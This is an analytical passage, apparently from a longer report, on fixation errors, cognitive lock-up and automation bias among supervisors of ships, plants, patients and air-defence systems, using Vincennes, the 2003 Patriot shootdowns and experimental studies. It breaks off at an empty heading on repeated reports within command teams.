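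Explaining away a contrary cue is not always a bias, because when no hypothesis fits every cue, an officer has to explain something away whichever one he chooses. An officer who gave up a hypothesis at the first contrary cue would soon have rejected them all. Training in critical thinking does not necessarily make officers this changeable. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues found in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* that it did not lower officers' confidence in their evaluations or make them hypersensitive to information.

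Aboard Vincennes, neither the F-14 hypothesis nor the airliner hypothesis fitted every cue. The aircraft's climb and lack of radar emissions did not fit an attacking F-14, while the reported military transponder reply, the unanswered warnings and the timetable did not fit an airliner. The aircraft was an airliner, even though that explanation needed more assumptions.

Some assumptions weaken a hypothesis much less than others, so counting them is not enough. A late flight and a silent pilot were ordinary events, but the military reply was hard to dismiss. Checking whether it had come from that aircraft therefore mattered more than explaining the other two cues.

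## Fixation errors and cognitive lock-up in fault management

An officer who explains away every contrary cue is making what researchers call a fixation error, a failure to revise a diagnosis although available evidence contradicts it. People who supervise power plants, ships' systems and anaesthetised patients make the same error. They can also experience cognitive lock-up, in which they stay with the present problem and turn late to a new one, even if it is more urgent. Some researchers use the two terms interchangeably, but either error can occur without the other. An engineer may diagnose a leaking pump correctly and still ignore a fire next door, or may misjudge the pump for an hour when nothing else needs attention.

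### Three forms of fixation error

Cook and Woods (2020), in a chapter on medical error that first appeared in 1994, point out that the first diagnosis is usually reasonable given what people know at the time. The error is failing to revise it when new evidence arrives. This failure counts as fixation only if it persists and the person had access to cues that could have prompted a revision. The second condition separates fixation from a simple lack of knowledge, but it is hard to apply fairly in hindsight.

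In 1990 De Keyser and Woods described three forms of the error. In the first, "everything but that", people consider many explanations but never the right one. An incident during a heart operation partly fits this form. A doctor started a device that drips in a drug to lower blood pressure, but a closed valve blocked the flow and the device sounded an alarm. When the doctor opened the valve, the drug ran in a steady stream. The device detected flow by sensing separate drops, so it gave the same alarm. By then the patient's blood pressure was falling. The doctor switched the device off, which cut the power but did not stop the drug. The team ruled out the device because it was off and looked for other causes of the low pressure.

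The equipment hid much of the evidence in that case, including the emptying bag, which hung behind an aluminium shield. The team also treated the low pressure with an ideal drug without knowing the cause, and the patient came to no harm. Cook and Woods call this disturbance management, in which people control a dangerous effect before looking for its cause.

In the second form, "this and nothing else", people stick to one explanation or course of action and may repeat it many times. They often carry on even when they notice it is not working. Big Think gives the example of pilot Martin Bromiley's wife, who died after doctors faced with a blocked airway concentrated on intubating her (passing a breathing tube into the windpipe) and did not turn to other ways of giving her oxygen.

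In the third form, "everything is OK", people discount signs that anything is wrong. The crew of USS Stark did this when the Iraqi jet turned towards the ship. A crew that mistakes an airliner for an attacker is more likely to be making the second form of error.

Fixation is more likely in garden-path problems, where early cues point strongly to a plausible but wrong answer and later, usually weaker cues point to the right one. Aboard Vincennes, the early report of an F-14 was specific and dramatic, while the evidence against it included a slowly rising number on a console. Cook and Woods count it as an error to stay with the wrong answer, but not to adopt it at first, because the same reasoning works on most problems. According to *On Reducing Fixation Errors*, advice from the anaesthesia safety foundation APSF, experienced staff as well as trainees find it difficult to recognise and correct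 a fixation error.

People can also revise a diagnosis too readily. Many changes in a patient or a plant are insignificant, and someone who follows every one may never form a coherent picture. Cook and Woods noted that researchers had hardly studied how people balance this risk against the risk of fixation.

### Experiments on cognitive lock-up

The best-known case of lock-up is Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which crashed near Miami in December 1972. Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, in *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering*, recount how the pilot learned of a problem with the landing gear, broke off the landing and switched on the autopilot to deal with it. While doing so, he missed an alarm and a remark from air traffic control about the aircraft's falling altitude. Most of the people on board died.

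Moray and Rotenberg (1989) studied lock-up using a simulated thermal-hydraulic plant with four subsystems. In one scenario, participants dealt with a single fault. In another, a second fault appeared in a different subsystem before they could have finished with the first. They took much longer to turn to the second fault than to the first, which Moray and Rotenberg attributed to people's limited capacity to process information.

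Anyone working alone will be slower to reach a second problem, however, so a delay is an error only if the person had a better option. Kerstholt, Passenier and colleagues (1996) provided one in *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*. Participants supervised four independent subsystems of a ship and had to request further information to find the cause of each fault. If another fault appeared, they could stabilise that subsystem to gain time for diagnosis. Most instead dealt with the faults one after another. They also generally stopped monitoring the rest of the ship while diagnosing a fault. But participants differed greatly in their strategies and in how well they reasoned.

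In *Fault management in supervisory control*, Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) had 39 students from maritime courses diagnose disturbances, some of which were false alarms. The students took longer to solve problems when there were false alarms. When faults spread from one subsystem to another, the students did poorly, partly because they again tended to handle the faults one at a time. Ships' crews face something similar to false alarms, since most contacts that attract attention are harmless but still take time to check.

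Jipp (2016) tested whether some people are more prone to lock-up than others. In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, 85 participants monitored automated aircraft functions, and in some cases a second failure followed the first. Participants reacted more slowly to the second failure. Those with better working memory and sustained attention generally reacted faster, by a small margin for the first failure and a larger one for the second. A supervisor who handles single contacts well may therefore struggle when several arrive together.

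*The effect of time pressure and task completion*, by Schreuder and Mioch, provides the clearest numbers. Its 46 participants, mostly students and research staff, fought fires on a simulated ship. To choose the right treatment for a fire, they asked up to four questions about it, and each answer took four seconds to arrive. While they were dealing with an ordinary fire, an urgent one appeared, marked by a different symbol. Participants gained one point if they put out an ordinary fire and lost one if they failed, while the urgent fire was worth three points either way. Those who finished the first fire before switching always lost the urgent one, but nobody had told them how long they had to put it out.

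Schreuder and Mioch varied when the urgent fire appeared. Participants finished the first fire before switching in 11 per cent of cases when the urgent fire came after one question of four, and in 43 per cent when it came after three. They also took longer to switch when it came later, 5.9 seconds on average compared with 4.1. Each participant completed every condition twice, and the share of cases with lock-up fell from 34 per cent the first time to 21 per cent the second. People apparently learned from watching the urgent fire burn down, but being close to finishing still made them more likely to stay with the first fire.

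### Time pressure and lock-up

Schreuder and Mioch found no effect of time pressure on cognitive lock-up. They gave participants either 55 seconds for the first fire, which was more than twice what they needed, or a limit so tight that the task took at least 88 per cent of the time available. Participants switched to the urgent fire equally often and equally fast in both conditions. Under the tight limit, leaving meant losing the first fire, which gave participants who were nearly finished an additional reason to stay, but this did not increase lock-up.

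In an earlier experiment in which participants dealt with emergencies on a ship, Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman (2006) did not find that pressure caused lock-up either. Overloaded participants switched between tasks much more than the best strategy required.

*The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* (2011) reports a different result for pilots. Researchers put 16 pilots in a realistic flight simulator, varied the time pressure and the number of tasks, and measured how long the pilots took to start a new, high-priority task. The results suggest that time pressure and a high number of tasks, together with the effort they demand, make lock-up more likely, but this evidence is tentative and comes from a small group.

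The flight-simulator study found that time pressure worsened lock-up, but Schreuder and Mioch did not, and neither did Grootjen's group. Jipp cites earlier research in which time pressure had an influence, but Jipp's own experiment, with 85 participants, varied only whether a second failure followed. The main comparisons in the two ship-control studies concerned the faults, the false alarms and the support participants received.

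The disagreement may come from the kind of deadline. Schreuder and Mioch used a fixed one and warned that a deadline that changes as events develop might have different effects. An approaching aircraft creates a changing deadline because it can speed up, turn away or descend. They also planned their sample size to give a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

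### Why people stay with the first problem

Moray and Rotenberg attributed lock-up to limited capacity, which predicts more lock-up when the first problem takes more thought. In 2004 Meij tested this with the same kind of fire-fighting task and found that a harder diagnosis made no difference. Participants had often detected the second fire but did not deal with it until they had put out the first. The experiment by Grootjen's group also counts against this explanation, because overloaded participants switched too much rather than too little. But Jipp's finding about working memory suggests that capacity does matter, though it may matter less for solving the first problem than for keeping a second one in mind.

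Another explanation is that people avoid switching because they are slower and less accurate just after they change tasks, and because when they return to the first one they have to find out what has happened in the meantime. Meij found much less lock-up when the benefits of switching obviously outweighed the drawbacks. But participants still stayed on the first task too long, and switched only when the drawbacks were disproportionately small.

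Mioch and colleagues built this idea into a computer model of a pilot. Each task has a priority, which rises while the task waits. The simulated pilot leaves the current task only if another task's priority exceeds its own by more than the switching cost:

switching cost = starting cost × (time pressure + number of active tasks)

Time pressure is the time the current task needs divided by the time available, and it counts as zero below 0.75. Suppose the starting cost is 1 and an officer has two active tasks because he is identifying one contact while a second waits. If he needs 10 seconds and has 20, the pressure is 0.5, so it counts as zero and the switching cost is 2. If he has only 12.5 seconds, the pressure is 0.8 and the switching cost rises to 2.8. A contact whose priority is higher by 2.5 would get his attention in the first case but not yet in the second.

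As in the experiments, the model produces a delay rather than permanent neglect, because the waiting task's priority keeps rising. But the model assumes an effect of time pressure that Schreuder and Mioch later failed to find. It also has no term for how close the current task is to completion, which was the strongest influence in their experiment.

Reluctance to leave a nearly finished task therefore has the best direct support. This reluctance may be partly sensible. Participants with one question left could finish about eight seconds sooner than those with three left, so they had less reason to think that finishing first would harm their handling of the urgent fire. It did every time, but they could not know this at first.

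The Psychologist describes an experiment in which Leroy gave 78 undergraduates a word task and then asked them to assess CVs. Those who had finished the word task under time pressure assessed the CVs better than those who had not finished it or had finished without pressure. Leroy suggests that finishing under pressure gives people a sense of closure, which frees their attention for the next task. A need for closure might therefore contribute to lock-up, although none of the lock-up experiments measured it.

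These explanations are compatible, and which matters most may depend on how a new problem appears. Kerstholt's participants could miss a fault because they had stopped monitoring, whereas Meij's had seen the second fire and postponed dealing with it. A louder alarm might help Kerstholt's participants but would do little for Meij's.

### Anaesthetists in a simulated emergency

People who are prepared to drop a diagnosis can still fail, as Rudolph (2003) found in *Into the big muddy and out again*, a study of fixation among doctors training as anaesthetists. She observed them in a simulated operating room with staff, real equipment and a computer-controlled mannequin. The patient was a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Soon after the doctor took over, the patient's blood oxygen began to fall. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung and several other causes were plausible,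 but each conflicted with some of the evidence. The actual cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube.

Rudolph tracked what the doctors said about their diagnoses, tests and treatments, and later reviewed the video with them. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008) report in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* that only nine of the 39 doctors diagnosed the problem correctly, and seven of those resolved it. The table gives averages for the four ways of working that Rudolph identified.

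| Way of working | Doctors | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | Doctors who resolved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

Stalled doctors could hardly form a diagnosis. Fixated doctors soon settled on a plausible but wrong one and kept returning to it. The largest group moved from one diagnosis to another without testing or treating any of them thoroughly, which Rudolph called diagnostic vagabonding.

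The successful doctors considered almost as many diagnoses as the vagabonding ones, but they took more than twice as many steps to test and treat each one, so they could rule it out or confirm it. Most of the doctors who failed had already thought of plenty of diagnoses, which is a problem for the usual advice to avoid fixation by thinking of more alternatives.

The evidence comes from 39 doctors and one emergency. Rudolph grouped the doctors by how they worked, so some of the differences in the table follow from the grouping. It is more informative that all seven successes came from the adaptive group. With other symptoms or more experienced doctors, though, fixation might have been the more common failure.

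### A model of diagnosis during action

Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009), in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, used these observations to build a mathematical model of someone who has to act in order to learn what is wrong. Morrison and colleagues describe its workings in their earlier version. The simulated doctor always has a leading diagnosis, whose plausibility starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three processes then run at the same time:

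- Acting: the doctor works through the tests and treatments for the leading diagnosis, and each step produces cues. The cues support the diagnosis if it is right and contradict it if it is wrong.
- Interpreting: the doctor adjusts the diagnosis's plausibility in response to the cues, but gives them less weight as the diagnosis comes to seem more plausible.
- Cultivating: an alternative diagnosis gains plausibility while the problem remains unsolved, though more slowly when the leading one seems very plausible. If the alternative catches up, it takes the lead, and the doctor starts again with the steps for that diagnosis.

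As a diagnosis comes to seem more plausible, the doctor pays less attention to cues that contradict it, which lets it seem more plausible still. Morrison and colleagues varied the strength of this effect in simulations where the first three diagnoses were wrong, the fourth was right and all later ones were wrong.

With a strong effect, the doctor fixated, becoming certain of the first diagnosis and never considering another. With a moderate effect, each wrong diagnosis seemed plausible for a while, then lost plausibility as contrary cues accumulated and gave way to the next. The fourth diagnosis was correct, and it remained the most plausible because the cues supported it. With a weak effect, the doctor rejected the wrong diagnoses even faster but also dropped the correct one, because a fifth became more plausible before the tests had produced enough support for the fourth.

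Some resistance to contrary evidence therefore helps, because it keeps a person on one diagnosis long enough to test it. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* draws the same conclusion about confirmation bias, which most researchers treat only as a fault. Morrison and colleagues warn that training people to avoid fixation may make them more likely to vagabond, or jump between diagnoses without testing them properly. They expect the risk to be greatest when the stakes and urgency are high, information arrives slowly and many explanations are plausible, especially if the person is inexperienced.

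Faster action can make up for weak commitment. When Morrison and colleagues repeated the vagabonding simulation with different speeds of acting, the slower doctors still dropped the right diagnosis, but the faster ones kept it. Small differences in speed could change the outcome. A person who doubts a diagnosis should therefore run the next test quickly before looking for another diagnosis.

The model reproduces the observations that Rudolph and colleagues used to design it, so the match is not independent evidence for it. Other causes could produce the same behaviour. For instance, slow thinking about alternatives leads to fixation in the model even without a stronger bias. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to choose between such explanations.

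### From faults to contacts

A supervisor with several contacts has to divide his attention much as someone with several faults does. He may want to finish identifying one aircraft before he looks at another, and the experiments suggest that he will want this most when he has almost finished. The petty officer aboard Vincennes was worried about lock-up when he feared that his officers would forget the approaching aircraft, though this worry may or may not explain his reports.

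The delays in the fire-fighting experiment were short. Participants took an average of 1.8 seconds longer to switch when they were close to finishing their current task, and an aircraft at 450 knots covers less than a quarter of a nautical mile in that time. The greater danger is that a supervisor will finish identifying one contact before he switches to another, which can delay him by minutes. He may also find the urgent problem harder to recognise than the participants did, because a symbol marked the urgent fire for them, while he often has to work out which contact is more dangerous before he can decide where to look.

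A ship's supervisor has options similar to the unused one of stabilising a second fault. He can have someone challenge a new contact by radio, assign an operator to watch it or make a weapon ready, and then return to the first contact. This can reduce a danger before he has decided its cause, as when the team treated low blood pressure before finding out why it was low.

An officer might also engage in vagabonding, thinking of a fighter, then a patrol aircraft, then an airliner as each report comes in, without checking the altitude or repeating the IFF query. Under Rudolph and colleagues' model, he would do better to keep one threat hypothesis long enough to make the check most likely to refute it. The hypothesis would be a working assumption rather than a premature commitment, because he would still be testing it.

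The comparison with faults no longer holds when someone is trying to deceive the crew. A blocked breathing tube produces the same symptoms whatever the doctor believes, and in the model, tests always count against a wrong diagnosis. An attacker, however, can choose what the crew sees. He may fly like an airliner, so that a check that usually distinguishes attackers from airliners no longer does, or send one aircraft to occupy the crew while another approaches. Lock-up would then help him, and a supervisor has reason to ask why a contact appeared when it did, a question a plant operator rarely has to ask.

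Acting also has different consequences for an anaesthetist and a supervisor. An anaesthetist often learns by treating, and can try another treatment if the first fails. A supervisor can learn by sending a radio warning or changing course, but if he fires on an airliner, he cannot undo it. The model therefore supports checking and warning sooner, but not firing sooner.

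## How a machine's first classification anchors the supervisor

A supervisor on a warship or at a missile battery often first sees a contact after software has labelled it "hostile" or "suspect". The label can mislead him in three ways. He may need less further evidence to accept the threat hypothesis, give too little weight to evidence against it, or take the label as the answer and stop looking. A supervisor who never checks a contact's altitude and one who checks it but discounts it may both fire on an airliner, but they need different kinds of help.

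### What a "hostile" label is worth

Suppose 2 per cent of the contacts in an area are hostile, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of the hostile contacts and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 contacts, 20 are hostile and 980 are harmless. The classifier flags 18 of the hostile contacts and 98 of the harmless ones, so only 18 of the 116 flagged contacts, or about 16 per cent, are hostile. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90 per cent divided by 10 per cent), so it raises the odds that a contact is hostile from 1:49 to 9:49.

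Suppose the supervisor looks at the radar data, sees a fast aircraft heading straight for the ship, and takes this as confirmation. If the classifier used the same speed and heading to produce the label, he has learned nothing new. But if he treats the data as independent evidence with the same likelihood ratio, he multiplies the odds by 9 again. The odds become 81 to 49, a probability of about 62 per cent. If an operator then reads the symbol off his own display and reports a hostile track, and the supervisor counts the report the same way, the probability reaches about 94 per cent.

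Looking at the data is still worthwhile because the track may only just have met the criteria, which would make it weaker evidence than a typical flagged track. If the likelihood ratio for such a borderline track is 3, the odds should be 3 to 49, a probability of about 6 per cent. The 3 replaces the 9 because both describe the same data.

The supervisor may also find evidence the classifier did not use. Suppose the classifier ignores altitude, and a steady climb is six times more likely from a harmless aircraft than from a hostile one. If the flagged aircraft is climbing steadily, the probability that it is hostile falls from 16 per cent to about 3 per cent. The supervisor needs to know which data the classifier used to tell whether evidence is new, and he cannot learn that from a one-word label.

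### Modelling a head start and a filter

Psychologists can separate a head start from a filter with evidence accumulation models, which treat a quick decision as a race. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) describe one version in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*. Each possible answer has its own running total of evidence, and the first total to reach a threshold determines the answer. The totals' starting points and speeds vary randomly between decisions, which is why people sometimes answer the same question differently. Researchers estimate the starting points, speeds and thresholds from people's answers and response times.

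Suppose a supervisor is judging a harmless aircraft. Ignoring random variation, evidence for "harmless" builds up at 20 points a second and evidence for "hostile" at 15, and he answers when either total reaches 100. The table shows what happens if a "hostile" label gives "hostile" a head start of 30 points, or if it acts as a filter that slows the evidence for "harmless" to 14 points a second. The last column shows his answer if he waits for 200 points instead.

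| Effect of the label | "Harmless" reaches 100 | "Hostile" reaches 100 | Answer at 100 | Answer at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 seconds | 6.7 seconds | Harmless | Harmless |
| Head start | 5.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds | Hostile | Harmless |
| Filter | 7.1 seconds | 6.7 seconds | Hostile | Hostile |

If there is time to wait for more evidence, a filter this strong is a more serious problem than the head start. More evidence corrects the mistake caused by the head start, because the 30 points matter less as the totals grow. With the filter, the supervisor discounts the later evidence too, so the mistake remains.

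The two effects also differ in how long people take to answer. A head start for the right answer makes people reach it sooner. If the label said "harmless", the supervisor would need only 70 more points and would answer after 3.5 seconds instead of 5. A filter that slowed the evidence for "hostile" would leave his time at 5 seconds. When the label is wrong, a mild filter only delays the right answer. If it slowed the evidence for "harmless" to 16 points a second, he would answer correctly after 6.3 seconds.

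### Experiments with air traffic advice

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues tested how advice affects people's judgments of whether aircraft will pass too close together. Their 24 participants, psychology students and members of a community research pool, watched pairs of converging aircraft on a simulated air traffic display and had eight seconds to judge each pair. Each participant made 2,400 decisions over two days, half without help and half with on-screen advice. The advice was right nine times in ten, about as often as the participants were on their own.

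| Condition | Correct answers | Average time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 94% | 2.08 seconds |
| Same kind of trial without advice | 89% | 2.03 seconds |
| Wrong advice | 73% | 2.48 seconds |
| Same kind of trial without advice | 89% | 2.02 seconds |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster, and wrong advice slowed down those who still answered correctly. One would expect this pattern if the advice acted as a filter. In Strickland and colleagues' fitted model, the advice mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer it contradicted, and added a little evidence for the answer it recommended. They also tested a version in which the advice could shift the thresholds, which is mathematically the same as a head start, and found no support for it.

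In this experiment, the advice and the aircraft appeared together, and participants answered about two seconds later. Aboard a ship, a label may have been on the display for minutes before the supervisor considers the track, so he has more time to form an opinion from it. The label could therefore influence him more than the advice influenced the participants.

The advice raised accuracy from 89 per cent to about 92 per cent across all the aided trials. But participants who gained the most from correct advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79. A crew's overall accuracy can also improve while most of the risk falls on one group, such as airline passengers if the classifier makes most of its mistakes on airliners leaving a military airfield.

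In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to agree or disagree with advice about whether X-rays showed a broken bone. Participants who took too long saw messages telling them to respond faster. The group agreed with 82 per cent of the correct advice and 26 per cent of the incorrect advice. The experimenters attributed some advice to an AI and some to other participants, which made no clear difference to how often people agreed, though people may discount the evidence less when they distrust the machine advising them.

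People took 90 milliseconds longer over the AI's advice than over human advice. In the model, this delay reflected a higher threshold, meaning that people wanted more evidence before answering. The result held in a second experiment that presented the human advice as coming from expert radiologists. Starting preferences did not differ between the advisers, but the experiments compared AI advice with human advice, not with no advice, so they could not detect a shift toward the recommended answer that was the same for both.

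### When the label ends the search

In the accumulation model, a label can end the search if it alone adds enough evidence to reach the threshold. Strickland's participants rarely seem to have relied on the advice this way, but the experimenters had warned them that accepting wrong advice would reduce their bonus much more than rejecting right advice. The actual penalty was nine times as large. Making supervisors accountable for their checks might also discourage them from letting a label end the search.

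The follow-up experiment *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared advice that was right 75 per cent of the time with advice that was right 95 per cent of the time. Participants mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser, but they treated the more reliable aid's advice as evidence for the recommended answer. People who trusted the aid more did this more strongly. In their 2026 guide, Strickland and colleagues conclude that people generally start using advice this way when the aid is more reliable than they are.

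Relying on a better judge is sensible, but it leaves people poorly prepared for the judge's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias when aids were consistently accurate than when their accuracy varied. A supervisor who has seen a classifier get 500 labels right has little reason from experience to check the next one.

Answers and response times alone cannot show whether someone stopped looking early or looked and discounted what they saw. In Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey's *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants had to uncover an X-ray image with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it each person examined before deciding. A similar record of which data a supervisor opened would help distinguish stopping early from discounting the evidence.

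### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after software had classified them as missiles. On the night of 22–23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

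In 2004, the British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado reported that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the crew's display showed it coming straight at them. The criteria for the missile classification were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired. The board thought the most likely reason for the lack of a reply was a fault in the Tornado's IFF.

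The crew did check the label before accepting it, but the check could add little because the system's criteria already included the lack of an IFF reply. Counting the missing reply again would repeat the error in the worked example. The board noted that the crew had about one minute to decide. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed.

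The decision looks premature only in hindsight, because that finding depends on knowledge the crew did not have. A real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery if they had waited too long. They were also following the rules of engagement for self-defence.

In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force on Patriot's performance in the war described a largely automatic system whose operators had been taught to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a classifier wrongly flagged just one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would produce 41 false alarms alongside those nine missiles, and fewer than one in five of its missile labels would be right. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

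### Machine advice under time pressure

Time pressure might make supervisors depend more on a machine's label, because they have less time to form their own view. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first judged the images on their own, then took a two-week break and judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they judged half the images with a ten-second countdown.

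The experts gave the AI more weight when a countdown put them under time pressure. If the AI's estimate was 10 percentage points higher, their final estimate was about 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 with it. The weight they gave their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

Relying more on advice under pressure can be reasonable. The experts' unaided estimates missed the true figure by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it, so they had reason to trust themselves less when rushed. With the AI's help, the average errors fell to 11.7 and 12.2 points.

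Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice. They defined a correct judgement as one on the right side of a cut-off of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. Experts switched to the wrong side, in line with the AI, in 19 of 280 judgements without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. But in these cases their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it.

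The AI improved the experts' average estimate, but across both conditions their judgments at the cut-off changed from right to wrong 38 times with the AI and from wrong to right 29 times. A supervisor deciding whether to fire faces a similar cut-off, so a classifier that improves a crew's average assessment may not improve the crew's decisions.

Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since experts sometimes disagree with themselves when they judge the same image two weeks apart. A group that judged the images twice without the AI's help would have shown how often this happens. With only 19 cases in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of time pressure on how often correct judgements changed.

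Other researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated aids and whether that helps. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes work by Rice and Keller (2009), in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they did as well as the aid or better because they followed it more.

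Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey found no such benefit in two luggage-screening experiments (*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*). Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite this as evidence that people can rely less on automation when time is short. They also cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people predicting students' performance with an AI's help were less able to move away from its answer under time pressure.

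The experiments do not directly contradict one another, because they differ in how reliable the aid was, when its advice appeared and what people had to judge. They suggest that time pressure can increase or reduce reliance on an aid. More reliance helps if the aid is more accurate than the hurried person on that kind of case, and does harm if it is less accurate. A crew that knows only a classifier's average accuracy cannot tell whether relying on it more would help or harm their judgment of an unusual contact.

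None of the experiments by Strickland's, Kahn's and Rosbach's groups measured the need for closure. If the theory holds here, people who want a definite answer should seize on a label they see before forming an opinion, but resist one that contradicts an opinion they already hold.

### Cadets and civilians revising a first judgement

Kahn and colleagues tested what happens when people judge before seeing advice. In 2025 they asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shapes of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. The cadets then usually saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries, of similar age and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

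In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

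They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. But the advice was correct in only about half the trials. If the percentages cover all trials, as the totals suggest, participants would have rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count therefore probably includes many cases where participants kept their answer because it already matched the advice, which would greatly exaggerate their distrust of the AI.

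The cadets' resistance to wrong advice may come partly from skill. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, little better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to follow advice. A difference between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also knew more about AI, and the two groups took part three years apart, so the comparison cannot show that military training explains the cadets' resistance.

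The cadets took account of how the adviser was described. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when they were told that it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told that it was still being tested. The civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The experimenters had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the cadets' sensible response to the description could not make them more accurate.

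Participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so the experiment tests whether a machine can make people revise a judgement, not how its classification affects people who see it before forming their own. Cadets who saw the label first might have followed wrong advice more often. The low rates suggest that forming an opinion first could protect a supervisor from a wrong label.

### Changing how the label appears

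Governments have begun to ask for protection against automation bias. In a provisional text of May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons asked for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a separate political declaration on military AI, which calls for training that helps personnel understand what their systems can and cannot do.

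Hiding the label until the supervisor has made his own judgement may help. In Rieger and Manzey's experiments, the aid reduced the harm done by time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. A supervisor who judges first cannot start from the label or use it to end his search. But he may freeze on his own first answer and then reject a correct label.

A supervisor who judges before seeing the machine's classification can still count the same evidence twice if he and the classifier both rely on speed and heading. His judgement adds more if he concentrates on information the classifier did not have.

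Hiding classifications would also make it harder to decide which of many contacts to examine. A display could instead flag a track for attention without showing its classification, or hide the classification only from the person who makes the final check. Either way, a separate judgement takes time, and the crew in the earlier example of a low-flying aircraft has only a minute.

Another measure is to replace the verdict "hostile" with the evidence. The display could list the track's speed, heading and altitude trend, and mark which of them count for and against an attack. The supervisor could then see which data the software had used, and would have no ready-made answer to accept. The US Navy tested a display based on a similar idea in its TADMUS programme.

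A less drastic change is to replace the one-word verdict with a graded one, such as "16 per cent likely to be hostile". This should help in principle, because it separates weak cases from strong ones, but *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* found that people performed about equally well whether an aid gave graded or yes-or-no judgements. Showing the underlying evidence might still help, since a percentage alone does not indicate which data produced it.

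Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A supervisor with a minute to decide may skip a long list of evidence and look for the word or colour that sums it up.

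Both measures also work only if the weapon holds fire until the supervisor decides. If he has only a veto, the system can fire while he is still forming his own judgement or reading the evidence. Protection against a mistaken launch then depends largely on the classifier's criteria, which were too broad in the Tornado's case.

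## Command teams and the first interpretation voiced

A supervisor usually sees a contact on a display and also hears about it from colleagues, who hear one another too. Suppose an identification operator says over the voice circuit that a track is "possibly a fighter". A colleague enters "fighter" beside the track, omitting "possibly". Another operator reads the label on his own screen and tells the weapons coordinator, who tells the captain. The captain has now come across the label several times, on the circuit, on the display and in person, but only one person has looked at the evidence. Aboard Vincennes, the crew adopted the label "F-14" from one supervisor's reading of an IFF reply.

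### What a repeated report is worth

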